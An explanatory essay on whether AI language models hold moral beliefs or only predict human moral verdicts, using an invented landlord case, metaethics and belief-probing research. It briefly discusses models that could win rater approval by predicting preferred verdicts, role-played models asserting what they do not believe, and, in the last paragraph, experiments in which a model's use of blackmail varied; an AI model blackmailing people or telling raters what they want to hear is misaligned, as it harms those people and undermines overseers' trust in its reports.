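# When an AI System Believes an Act Is Wrong and When It Only Predicts That People Will Say So

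## What is the difference between believing an act wrong and predicting that people will call it wrong?

To hold a moral belief is to take an act to be right or wrong, whatever other people think of it. Most adults hold many such beliefs and also know fairly well which acts their neighbours condemn, so they seldom need to distinguish the two in daily life. With AI systems, people do need to distinguish them. A language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question, can often predict accurately how people will judge an act. Whether the model itself believes the act is wrong is a separate question, and researchers in philosophy of mind, metaethics (the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true) and machine learning disagree about what would settle it.

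### The landlord case

In an invented town, a landlord turns away tenants of one religion, and 80% of the residents approve. When somebody asks an AI system how many residents approve, it answers 80%. Does the system believe that the landlord is acting wrongly?

The system's answer is correct about the residents, but it doesn't show whether the system believes the landlord is acting wrongly. The system may believe that, may believe the landlord is within their rights, or may have no view of the landlord at all. It has certainly made a moral prediction, which is an estimate of the verdict that some group of people gives or would give on an act. A verdict is any answer, from a person or a system, to the question of whether the act is wrong. A system whose only states concerning right and wrong are moral predictions is a pure predictor. It could be very good at forecasting how opinion in the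 town splits by age, or how the split would shift if the landlord turned away people of a different religion. Even so, its only states about the landlord's conduct would be about somebody's opinion of that conduct.

A moral prediction is itself a belief, if the system has beliefs at all. Philosophers use "belief" broadly, for the attitude we have whenever "we take something to be the case or regard it as true" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). This doesn't require deliberation, and most beliefs are as ordinary as the belief that one has a head. A belief's content is what the believer takes to be true. The landlord question therefore contrasts two contents, one about what the residents think and one about what the landlord does, rather than contrasting believing with something weaker.

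The prediction and the moral belief are true under different conditions. The prediction is true if 80% of residents approve, whatever the landlord does. If moral beliefs can be true, which some philosophers deny, this one is true if the landlord's conduct is wrong, regardless of how the residents feel about it.

The belief and the prediction also respond to different evidence. A better survey showing approval at 60% refutes the prediction but gives no reason by itself to change the moral belief. The news that the families turned away had to leave town bears directly on whether the landlord acts wrongly, but it bears on the prediction only if residents hear of it and care. A person might still treat 80% approval as a reason to think the landlord's conduct acceptable, as one takes a neighbour's word on other things. That inference assumes that the residents are good judges of such conduct,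 which is false if most of them share the landlord's prejudice. The prediction does not depend on that assumption. If a campaign brings approval down to 20% over five years, the predictor has to revise its estimate, but someone who thought the landlord wrong from the beginning does not have to change their view.

Beliefs also come in degrees, so a moral verdict given as a number can be ambiguous. A system might be 95% confident that 80% of residents approve. The 95% is its degree of confidence, and the 80% is part of what it believes. If the system outputs 0.2 when asked whether the landlord acts wrongly, it could be 20% confident that the conduct is wrong, or nearly certain that a fifth of the town thinks so. Measuring a model's confidence is hard in any case. Millière and Buckner report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that Keeling and Street object to all three usual methods: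 a confidence stated in words varies with the randomness of text generation, agreement among repeated answers depends on settings the user chooses, and the probability a model gives to a word is not the probability of a claim.

### "Most people approve, but it is wrong"

The 20% in the town who object can say this without seeming to contradict themselves. If "wrong" meant "condemned by most residents", they would simply be miscounting.

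Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that "right" means something more than whatever feature of an act someone cites to explain why it is right. If someone says an act is right because it keeps a promise, we can still ask whether keeping the promise was right. We can likewise ask whether a popular act is right. Sparks recalls that majorities have at various times preferred to keep people in subservient roles because of their sex or race, and holds that evil preferences should count for nothing even if everyone shares them. This argument is about what the words mean, and it leaves room for metaethical views on which wrongness depends in some way on what people approve or would approve. On those views, the belief and the prediction differ less.

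A person can believe an act is wrong while predicting that people won't call it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief mentions a Muscovite who in 1937 believes that Stalin's purges are morally wrong but keeps quiet. This person would presumably be excellent at predicting what people would say in public, since their safety depended on it.

### Why training on human text sharpens the question

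Developers build a conversational model in two stages. In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Pretraining on up to trillions of words produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Post-training then adapts the model to conversation using example responses, commonly followed by human ratings of its own answers. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a second AI model that learns to predict what users will like usually takes over some of the rating.

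Pretraining and post-training both use human verdicts in place of a correct answer. A base model that has to continue a letter to the town's newspaper does better if it has learned what residents of such towns think of such landlords, and better still if it can tell from the first paragraph whether the writer belongs to the 80% or the 20%. Its training objective does not favour either letter. Post-training narrows the range of verdicts, because the model now answers as a single respondent and raters prefer some verdicts to others. A post-trained model may well call the landlord's conduct wrong, but a model could earn the raters' approval by predicting which verdict they prefer.

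We can't conclude that a language model is a pure predictor just because developers trained it to predict. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. It mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it leaves out post-training. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point with evolution, which favours reproductive success but has produced humans who track the truth in some domains. A model might predict moral text partly by representing that an act is cruel or unfair and working out what follows. Training on prediction doesn't rule this out, but that is no evidence that any model works this way.

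*Moral Machine* and *Delphi* are systems based on moral verdicts gathered from crowds. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes a stronger case for them by comparing them with image classifiers, which also learn from crowdworkers' labels. A classifier's output on a blurred photograph is a determination of what the photograph shows, and it can be right where no crowdworker would be. The paper argues that, so far as the moral systems work on the same principles, they are best understood as aiming at correct moral judgements and not at forecasts of crowdworkers' verdicts. The comparison is weakest on the point that matters for the landlord, which is how to check an answer. Somebody can often find the sharp original of a blurred photograph and see who was right, but a judgement of the landlord's conduct can be checked only against other verdicts.

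### Why right answers tell so little

Suppose researchers test a system on a hundred acts that nearly everybody condemns, such as beating a stranger for fun. A system that believes these acts are wrong will score close to 100, and so will one that only predicts that people will call them wrong.

The same difficulty arises with plain facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault under a camera, with a "reporter" that humans train to answer questions about what happened in the room. The reporter might learn to state what the system has worked out about the diamond, or it might learn to predict what a human would conclude from the video. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers when humans can tell from the video what happened, and nothing in the training data favours either. Their answers differ only when a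 thief fools the camera.

The landlord's town corresponds to the fooled camera, but a single answer about it can't show whether the system believes the conduct is wrong or only predicts that people will say so. If the system calls the landlord's conduct wrong when 80% of the town disagrees, it may still be repeating another group's verdict, such as that of the raters who shaped its post-training or of most people who have written about housing discrimination. For almost any verdict, there is some group that would give it. To design a useful test, researchers have to specify in advance which group a pure predictor would be predicting, and then find acts on which that group's verdict would differ from the system's supposed belief.

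A system may also do neither well. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes 2022 work by Albrecht and colleagues in which language models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets, but the researchers could then flip the verdicts by rewording the cases without changing their moral content. This is evidence against both moral belief and competent moral prediction, since rewording a case changes neither the act nor, in most cases, what people think of it. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) reports that May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current tests do not prove moral competence in AI models.

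A better design asks a model separate questions about the same act. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts about a person who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Some prompts asked "Is it right to report it?" and others "Do people report it?" In every model, the median share of answers in favour of reporting was above 0.9 on the first question. On the second, it was much lower and varied a good deal with the seriousness of the crime and the closeness of the relationship. When the culprit was a best friend caught in a burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting is right but that people do not do it.

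So these models distinguish what is right from what people do. The landlord case requires a distinction between what is right and what people would call right, because people who would shield a brother may still say that reporting him is right. The experiment compares rightness with predicted behaviour, but it doesn't ask the models to predict what people would call right. The paper also explains its rightness question as one about "socially approved or disapproved behavior", which a system that only predicts people's verdicts could answer in full.

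Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property of the sentence from those numbers, such as whether the sentence is true. Probes have shown that what a model says can differ from what its internal states mark as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained the model Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in the character of historical figures, until it identified as the character in 98% of replies. They then probed it on falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, training raised the average score of these falsehoods by only 0.05. A model that condemns the landlord because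 a prompt has cast it as a reformer may likewise say the act is wrong without believing it.

But probes have the same problem as the hundred easy cases. Researchers train them on statements whose truth is settled, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that for such statements, being true coincides with other properties, such as being both true and believed by most Westerners. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), a study of truth probes, acknowledges that a model's supposed beliefs are hard to separate from commonly held ones. Similarly, a probe trained to detect wrongness using acts that everyone condemns might detect condemnation instead.

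### Four tests for moral belief

Whether the system counts as believing that the landlord acts wrongly depends on what makes any state a belief with a given content. Four answers from philosophy can serve as tests.

- The functionalist test ascribes the belief if an internal state plays the role of that belief in inference, learning and action. In the landlord case the state would have to respond to facts about the refusals and affect, for example, what the system advises the landlord to do.
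- The interpretationist test ascribes the belief if the best overall interpretation of the system's behaviour includes it, whatever the machinery inside.
- The teleosemantic test gives a state its content according to the function for which evolution, learning or training selected states of its kind. It asks whether training selected the state to track wrongness or to track opinion.
- The assertion-based test ascribes the belief if the system can sincerely assert that the landlord acts wrongly and others can hold it to that assertion.

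The tests overlap but can disagree. Functionalists commonly count a tendency to assert what one believes as part of the role of belief. But two states with the same causal role today may differ in function because they have different histories, in which case they count as the same under the functionalist test but not under the teleosemantic one. Each test also needs more detail before anyone can apply it. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed criteria for the kind of internal state the functionalist test is meant to identify. Philosophers dispute how far a moral belief must move its holder to act, and the contested case is the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgements but is not moved by them at all.

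None of the four requires consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that such theories don't usually try to explain how anyone is conscious of meanings, and Dennett, a leading interpretationist, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs. Some philosophers would object. Smithies holds that to believe something is to be disposed to feel conviction, which implies that a system without feelings has no beliefs, including moral ones.

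A system's moral beliefs can also be mistaken since, as Sparks remarks, making a moral judgement does not guarantee getting it right. The residents who approve of the landlord because they think the refusals perfectly proper have a moral belief, and a system that shared their view would have one too. A pure predictor that forecast the verdicts of wise and decent people could give the correct answer every time without having any moral beliefs.

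## Must someone who believes an act wrong be moved by it?

When a resident of the landlord's town comes to believe that the refusals are wrong, the neighbours expect the resident to hesitate before doing the same with a spare room, to say something to the landlord, or at least to feel awkward at the landlord's table. They don't expect any of this from a resident who only learns that 80% of the town approves. That resident can note the figure, use it in a council election or forget it. Many philosophers think this difference sets moral belief apart from other belief. If they are right, it may also separate a moral believer from a pure predictor.

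Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, retell an example by the philosopher Michael Smith. Someone at home on a Sunday wonders whether to give to famine relief, and a friend persuades them that they should. When a collector comes to the door, we expect them to give. If they don't, we look for a special explanation, such as second thoughts or weakness of will. If the friend had only convinced them that giving was good etiquette, their failure to give would need no explanation.

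The motivation can be slight, and stronger wishes can outweigh it. It can also take many forms. In *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, Lenman (1999) notes that someone who thinks swearing wrong might stop swearing, raise their children not to swear, or vote for the No Swearing Party. Most residents of the landlord's town have no flats to let, and neither does an AI system, so their motivation would have to show in what they say, whom they support and what they refuse to help with.

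### Internalism, externalism and expressivism

Motivational internalists hold that a genuine moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. Externalists accept that moral judgements usually motivate people but deny that they must. They think the motivation comes from something other than the judgement, such as sympathy, a desire to be moral, or a wish to be able to justify oneself to others.

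The dispute bears on what kind of mental state a moral judgement is, because on a widely held view that goes back to David Hume, a belief never moves anyone without a desire. Faraci and McPherson explain this view with Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a detective who follows a shopper around a store. Both carry a list. The shopper uses the list to decide what to put in the cart, while the detective writes down what is already there. Desires work like the shopper's list, and beliefs work like the detective's, which is wrong if it says "butter" and the cart has none.

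If every moral judgement motivates, as internalism holds, and no belief motivates by itself, as the Humean view holds, then moral judgements are not beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) traces much of the metaethics of the past eighty years to this argument. Expressivists accept the conclusion and take moral judgements to be attitudes of approval, disapproval or planning, which do not describe moral facts. On this view, the judgement of a resident who calls the refusals wrong is more like the shopper's list, which guides what he buys, than the detective's, which records it.

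Externalists reject the first premise, and philosophers such as John McDowell reject the second, holding that a moral belief can motivate by itself. Smith keeps a version of both. On his account, to judge an act right is roughly to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do it is incoherent, so moral judgement necessarily motivates people insofar as they are rational. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives up parts of his original argument but is still convinced that the solution is a rationalism of this kind.

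### The amoralist

Externalists rely mainly on the example of the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgements but is not moved by them at all. David Brink argued in 1989 that we can imagine such a person and that some probably exist, which would make internalism false. One of the most carefully drawn examples is Sigrun Svavarsdóttir's Patrick, whom Bromwich describes at length in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*. Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger with almost no sacrifice. When a friend tells him that he is morally obliged to help, he readily agrees but says he can't be bothered, and he shows no regret afterwards.

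An internalist can say that Patrick doesn't mean it, or that he has a weak motive that his laziness overrides. Svavarsdóttir thinks the burden of proof is on internalists, because their view rules out in advance the simplest reading of what Patrick says. Bromwich responds with a twin sister, Patricia, who agrees just as readily and does help. Here externalists must rule out in advance that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivated her, so who bears the burden of proof depends on the example. Bromwich also argues that we find amoralist cases in general believable only because amoralists apply moral words correctly, which internalists can accept.

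Evidence from brain injury has not settled the question. Adina Roskies pointed to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They reason about moral questions at a normal level and reach ordinary verdicts, yet they often fail to act on them, and their skin shows none of the usual electrical response to emotionally charged material. Roskies called them walking counterexamples to internalism. Critics answer that the patients do have some motivation, or that they no longer make real moral judgements. The missing skin response is indirect evidence about motivation, and no measurement of these patients could refute the second answer, because it depends on what counts as a moral judgement.

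Other cases have persuaded many internalists to weaken their claim. A severely depressed mother may firmly believe that she ought to keep to her baby's feeding times and feel no motivation to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an aid worker who decides after 20 years that she has done enough, though she still judges that she ought to go on. Neither woman seems to have stopped understanding the word "ought". Some internalists therefore claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are rational, or psychologically normal. Bromwich objects that a thesis with so many exceptions is hard to distinguish from externalism.

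### Hare's inverted commas

R. M. Hare gave an earlier reply to the amoralist in 1952. He pointed out that people sometimes use a moral word to mean only what others call by that name, and can mark this use in print with inverted commas. For example, an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence might tell the judge he knows what he did was "wrong". On Hare's account, the amoralist also uses moral words in this way, with or without intent to deceive. Lenman calls an inverted-commas judgement "an effectively sociological claim", since it is about what people conventionally regard as good or bad.

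This describes a pure predictor almost exactly. If such a system says that the landlord acts wrongly, the most it can mean is that some group condemns the landlord. Hare's account also explains how it could be so good at this. Lenman compares the amoralist to an atheist who interprets Scripture better than believers do. A predictor could likewise tell the residents that their own rule about hospitality to strangers covers the families they turned away, and they might have to admit it was right. But a scholar who attributes very odd religious views to St Paul has misread him, even if a believer could hold those views. Similarly, a pure predictor can depart from a group's stated opinions only as far as a good interpretation of that group allows.

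The fit is imperfect in one respect, because a pure predictor can still be moved by its predictions. A resident with no opinion of the landlord's conduct might dread disapproval so much that they never do what they predict most neighbours would condemn. A developer could give a system a similar motivation by combining accurate predictions of its raters' verdicts with a lasting goal of earning their approval. When the raters changed their minds, the system's conduct would change too. So even if internalism is true, evidence that a system acts on its verdicts leaves open whether it holds moral beliefs.

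Smith makes a related objection to externalism. He argues that if a good person's motivation comes from a general desire to do whatever is right, that person cares about justice or a friend's welfare only because doing so is right, which he calls a fetish. Externalists reply that a good person can have the general desire and also care directly about the friend. The conformist has neither motive, so without the neighbours' disapproval, nothing in the conformist's motivation would protect the tenants from the landlord.

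Brink would not count a pure predictor as an amoralist, because his amoralist believes that certain demands really are moral, not just moral by convention, and ignores them. So internalists and externalists can agree that a pure predictor has no moral beliefs. They disagree about whether a machine has them if it represents the landlord's conduct as wrong, regardless of what anyone thinks of it, but is indifferent.

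### Smith's blind person with an instrument

Hare's reply works less well for an amoralist whose verdicts differ sharply from everyone else's, since that person can hardly be repeating what others think. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith gives a reply that doesn't depend on inverted commas. He imagines someone blind from birth who has always worn an instrument that lets them feel, through the skin, how surfaces reflect light. They call tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as any sighted person, and Smith asks whether they have colour concepts.

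Some philosophers would say that the blind person judges surfaces to be red, because the blind person applies "red" to the same things as everyone else and the same property of those things explains why. On this view, sight is just the usual way of finding out what is red. Others would say that having the concept of red includes being able to have the visual experience of red in suitable conditions, so the blind person labels surfaces correctly without judging them to be red.

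Externalists treat the amoralist as the first group treats the blind person. They think the amoralist applies "wrong" to the correct acts, for the right reasons, and lacks only the motivation that commonly accompanies moral judgement. Internalists treat motivation as the second group treats visual experience. Smith concludes that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail".

Smith doesn't have to win the argument about colour. Both sides accept that the blind person's labels are reliable, so reliability can't decide between them. Externalists likewise can't show that the amoralist has moral concepts just by pointing to the amoralist's skill with moral words. Bromwich supports this with a case from Tyler Burge. A man picks out sofas as accurately as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if anybody sat on them.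 He can identify sofas but misunderstands what a sofa is. Bromwich concedes that an amoralist needn't hold any such odd theory. The case therefore shows that someone can use a word correctly without understanding the concept, but leaves open whether this is true of the amoralist.

Real blind people learn about colour mostly from conversation, so they resemble a language model more than Smith's imaginary person does. The Psychologist reports on a study in which 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people named the usual colours of 54 kinds of object and judged whether two objects of the same kind would probably match. The blind participants knew fewer of the specific colours, but they made the same inferences about which kinds of thing have a consistent colour, and they could explain why. According to *Consensus Paper*, a survey of research on abstract concepts, many blind people also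 know that red is closer to orange than to green. So a person can learn a good deal about colour from language, including its role in explanations. Still, *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf* cites brain recordings in which blind adults respond differently to "rainbow" than to either abstract words such as "freedom" or words for things they can perceive, such as "rain". These findings count against the idea that blind people only repeat word associations, but they are compatible with the view that the experience of red is part of the concept.

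The analogy is weakest where it pairs sight with motivation. Sight is a way of detecting colour, whereas motivation usually follows the judgment that an act is wrong. An amoralist might detect cruelty in the ordinary way, by noticing what it does to people, and differ from others only in not being moved by it. A blind person lacks the ordinary way of detecting colour. There is also no agreed way to calibrate a moral instrument. Anyone can check the colour instrument against a paint chart, but people who disagree about the landlord would also disagree about which readings were correct.

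A pure predictor has a weaker claim to moral beliefs than Smith's blind person has to colour concepts. Smith's blind person names colours using an instrument that responds to the surface itself. A pure predictor is like a blind person who has no instrument and asks the neighbours what colour things look to them. Under a yellow street lamp that makes everyone mistake a white car for a cream one, the neighbours would say cream, though the instrument would still register white. So someone who thinks the wearer of the instrument has colour concepts can consistently deny that a pure predictor has moral beliefs.

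It also matters whether the person was ever moved by their moral judgements. Someone who goes blind at 40 keeps the concept of red, and the depressed mother is more like that person than like someone born blind. Faraci and McPherson discuss a newcomer who grew up without ethical concepts, joins a society that has them, and learns to follow its conversations and use "ought" as others do, but never feels motivated to do what they say they ought to do. Many people who would credit the depressed mother with a moral judgement hesitate to credit the newcomer with one. A base model that has learned moral vocabulary entirely from text looks much like the newcomer.

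### Could everyone be an amoralist?

Lenman thinks a single amoralist seems possible only because other people are not amoralists. He imagines a planet called Amorality, whose inhabitants are much better than we are at finding out moral facts. Their universities have morality departments, where moral scientists record these facts as astronomers record distant stars, but the facts never affect anyone's conduct. Lenman finds the story preposterous and argues that it shouldn't be if externalism were true.

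Lenman adds a regress argument that also applies to pure predictors. If everyone used "good" to mean what other people call good, each person would be making a claim about what others think others think, and so on without end. He compares this to a beauty contest in which entrants rank photographs and their own votes determine the correct ranking. People can play because they also use the word "beautiful" directly, outside the contest. If they used it only in the contest, they would have no idea what to rank. A town of only pure predictors would have the same problem, because nobody would have an opinion of the landlord to predict.

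That is a decisive objection to a community of pure predictors, but a weaker one to a community of Brink's amoralists, whose judgements are about acts. Against the amoralists, Lenman has to rely on how absurd the planet seems. Externalists can answer, with Faraci and McPherson, that moral talk probably arose because people cared about cooperation, prudence and one another, and wanted to keep track of what served those concerns. A society that cared about none of these would have had no reason to develop the vocabulary, so Lenman's planet is bizarre whether or not moral judgements necessarily motivate.

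Bedke's purposivism, published in 2009, explains why one amoralist is easier to accept than a whole community of them. Bedke holds that one purpose of moral judgements is to motivate, and that a state without this purpose is not a moral judgement. A state can have the purpose and fail to fulfil it, just as a diseased heart that pumps badly is still a heart because of what hearts are for. A water pump connected to an artery is not a heart, for the same reason. On Bedke's account, moral judgements get their purpose from history, because the practice of judging one's own conduct persisted partly by getting people to act in ways that helped them cooperate. Patrick's judgement is then a defective moral judgement, but a community whose judgements had never had the purpose of motivating anyone would have no moral judgements at all.

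Purposivism also accounts for the decent person who, on one bad afternoon, isn't moved by a moral belief they sincerely hold. Hare would have to say that on that afternoon they were only reporting convention, which is hard to believe. A drawback of purposivism is that nobody can tell from a system's present behaviour whether it is making a moral judgement, because two systems that behave identically might differ in what their states are for. Whether training could give a machine's states such a purpose depends on how functions determine content, which teleosemantic theories try to explain.

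A looser version of internalism requires only that moral judgements normally motivate people in the speaker's linguistic community. A language model might meet this requirement, since its moral words come from people whom moral judgements do motivate. But the example of the newcomer suggests that producing a community's sentences may not be enough to belong to it.

### Minimal and robust belief

*The Moral Belief Problem* (Sinclair, 2006) shows how expressivists can keep the word "belief" for moral views, even though they think nobody has moral beliefs in the detective's sense. "Does the system believe the landlord acts wrongly?" can therefore be a sensible question even if expressivists are right. Moral sentences behave like ordinary factual ones in that they fit into conditionals ("if the refusals are wrong, the council should act") and have standards of correct use. Some philosophers hold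 that this is enough for a sincere moral statement to express a belief, which would quickly refute expressivism.

Sinclair answers by distinguishing two kinds of belief. A minimal belief is whatever state of mind a person expresses by sincerely asserting a sentence of this well-behaved sort. A robust belief is a minimal belief that also has the function of matching the world. Sinclair considers a weaker condition, that people can criticise the state when its content fails to match the world, but every minimal belief meets it. We use most beliefs as we use maps, to find our way around, and they are useful because we take them to be accurate. Moral convictions might have a different function, such as coordinating people's attitudes. They would then be minimal beliefs but not robust ones, and both expressivists and their critics would be partly right.

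The distinction has an odd result in the landlord's town. A pure predictor's estimate that 80% of residents approve has the function of matching the world, so it meets the condition for robustness. The objecting residents' conviction that the landlord acts wrongly might be only minimal. The predictor's state would then be more belief-like than theirs, even though it is about the residents' approval rather than whether the landlord acts wrongly.

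Producing the right sentence isn't enough to give a system even a minimal moral belief, because Sinclair's definition requires sincerity. On robustness, he says a thing can get its function from present use as well as past selection. If someone uses a mallet to break open a chocolate egg, that is the mallet's function for the occasion, whatever mallets were made for. So how a machine and its users now use its moral verdicts could matter as much as how training produced them.

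### Sparks's reflective distance

According to Sparks, making moral judgements requires reflective distance, which neither motivation nor accuracy provides. A person with this distance can stand back from any goal, including their own, ask whether pursuing it is right, and let the answer affect what they do. Sparks argues that a system trained to predict human moral judgements lacks this ability. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, also lacks it because it cannot question whether the reward is worth having. Sparks extends the point to machines that learn their goals by watching what people prefer. Even if such a machine became certain of what humans want, it would still need to be able to ask whether doing it was right.

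A pure predictor could produce the question "But is it right to aim at this?" and an answer to it, but the answer would be another prediction of what people would say about the aim.

The requirement could exclude many people. A five-year-old who thinks it wrong to hit the baby has probably never examined a goal in this way, and some devout adults find it impossible to ask whether obeying God is right. Sparks accepts a similar exclusion for moral theorists, holding that someone who slavishly treats every moral question as a question about maximising utility, and can't wonder whether maximising is right, fails to make a moral judgement. That seems too strong, because such a utilitarian who condemns the landlord because of the harm to the families surely thinks that the landlord is acting wrongly.

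The requirement is more plausible if it concerns an ability that people seldom use. Most adults can question most of their goals when something forces them to, as when a friend of the landlord meets one of the families. Nearly all adults meet the requirement on this reading, though it is a better test of a mature moral thinker than of a single moral belief. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) sets a higher bar for saying that an AI has its own ethics. The AI must work out which principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Few of the objecting residents worked out for themselves that landlords shouldn't discriminate by religion. Most believe it because they learned it from parents, teachers or the law.

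Faced with a machine that says the landlord acts wrongly, the three camps would look for different things:

- **Internalists** would demand a judgement about the conduct itself that gives the machine some motivation to act accordingly, such as reluctance to draft the refusal letters. Most would allow for malfunction. A separate goal of pleasing raters could not supply the motivation.
- **Externalists** would demand a state that represents the refusals as wrong, whatever the town or the raters think, and that responds to reasons such as the harm to the families. The machine could be entirely indifferent.
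- **Expressivists** would demand an attitude or plan against such conduct, which the machine brings to new cases and to its own choices. More accurate knowledge of the town, or of anything else, would not be enough without it.

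## What role must an internal state play to count as a moral belief?

Internalists and externalists disagree about one effect of moral belief, but both describe the belief by its causes and effects. Functionalists think any state is a belief because of its causes and effects, whether it occurs in neurons or in computer chips. To apply the functionalist test, we therefore look inside the AI system for a state that plays the role that the belief "the landlord acts wrongly" plays in a person.

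An internal state's role consists of its typical causes, the inferences it supports and its effects on action. Suppose a landlord refuses to rent to families because of their religion. People who learn of this typically come to believe that the landlord is acting wrongly. They infer that the landlord owes the families an apology and that another landlord who did the same would also be acting wrongly. If asked to write the next refusal letter, they hesitate. The prediction that most residents approve of the refusals has a different role. People base it on surveys and overheard conversations, and they infer from it that a council candidate who attacks the landlord will lose votes.

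Sinclair (2017) points out in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* that a state's role also includes the effects it would have in combination with states the thinker does not now have. A resident with no room to let may never act on the belief, but it would affect what they did if they inherited a house.

Functionalism can't settle whether an AI system has beliefs until someone specifies in detail the role a belief must play. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) shows this for language agents, which store their memories as English sentences. If the role consists only of dispositions to think and behave in certain ways, these agents can have beliefs. If everyday assumptions about belief define the role, they probably already have them, because their designers built them to fit those assumptions. But if the role has to match how human minds work in detail, they may have none. The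 role of a moral belief is even harder to specify, because ordinary people disagree about whether such a belief has to motivate whoever holds it.

On any of these versions, a state has to do more than carry information to count as a moral belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, although the snow has no knowledge of it. Similarly, a probe might recover from a model's activations whether an act is wrong, even if the model never uses that information.

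### Four criteria, applied to "wrong"

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism by which a model marks sentences as true or false and then uses the mark to generate text. They propose four criteria for such a mechanism, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A moral belief would be such a mark on a sentence like "The refusals are wrong".

**Accuracy** requires the marks to be mostly correct on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein limit the criterion to settled matters, so a test could include "Paris is in France" but not "humans have free will". Very few moral claims would qualify, and those would be easy cases, which can't show whether the marks track wrongness or condemnation.

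The link between accuracy and performance doesn't help identify moral beliefs either. A post-trained model can get high ratings by predicting its raters' verdicts. True moral beliefs would explain that success only if the raters usually judge correctly.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies the same four criteria to emotion and finds no direct counterpart to accuracy, because fear doesn't get a fact right or wrong. The nearest counterpart is whether the fear is appropriate to the situation, which is a question of value. Expressivists could say the same about judgments that an act is wrong. People who believe in moral facts would disagree, but they also lack a set of known correct answers to check those judgments against.

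Researchers could replace accuracy with reasonableness and ask whether the state responds to relevant facts, such as what happened to the families. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this for factual beliefs because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. For moral beliefs it seems the better choice, since researchers can change the facts of a case without knowing which moral answers are correct.

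**Coherence** requires beliefs to be consistent with one another and degrees of confidence to obey the laws of probability. It also requires the method of reading beliefs to give the same result for sentences with the same meaning and to work on compound sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that one kind of probe did badly on this requirement, with its accuracy on common facts falling from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In the moral case, a system that is confident the refusals are wrong should have little confidence that they are permissible.

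But coherence can't distinguish a degree of moral belief from an estimate of public opinion. Suppose every resident has a definite and consistent view. The share who accept a claim is then the probability that a randomly chosen resident accepts it, so these shares obey the laws of probability, just as degrees of confidence should. For example, if 60% think the refusals wrong and 60% think the rents wrong, then between 20% and 60% must think both wrong. If one person is 60% confident that each is wrong, the same limits apply to their confidence that both are. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein can list "believed by most Westerners" among the properties that pass a coherence test.

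With yes-or-no verdicts, however, a coherence test could expose a system that reports majority verdicts as its own. A majority may condemn the refusals and a majority may condemn the rents while only 20% condemn both, so the system would say that each is wrong but deny that both are. Someone who flatly believes that each is wrong can't consistently deny that both are, but a person who counts 60% confidence as belief would show the same pattern as the system.

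**Uniformity** requires a single method of reading the state to work across subjects. The evidence is mixed even for plain facts. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the pattern that marked truth differed between sentences about cities and their negations. For morality, a method that detects wrongness in examples of theft should also work for cruelty, broken promises and the landlord's refusal. If it worked only for discrimination in housing, it might be detecting illegality. The reading should also stay the same when researchers move the landlord to a town that condemns such refusals. That test would rule out a predictor of local opinion, but not a predictor of the opinion of one fixed group, such as the raters.

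A model could fail the uniformity criterion and still have moral beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because it makes beliefs easier to find, and they accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. People may well judge cruelty and disloyalty by different processes too.

**Use** requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the state and seeing what changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model was using the state. They could also alter the state for "the refusals are wrong" and see what the model advises the landlord. But changed advice to the landlord is worse only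 by some moral standard, while a newspaper is plainly worse advice for someone who wants to stay dry.

The model's estimate of public approval might also affect its advice, so researchers would need to alter each state while holding the other fixed. Even a clear effect would show that the state plays only part of the role of a moral belief. Zare makes this point about experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which changing the model's representations of emotion changed how often it used blackmail. The experiments show that these representations have some effects, but not that they have the full range of effects an emotion has on attention, memory and readiness to act.

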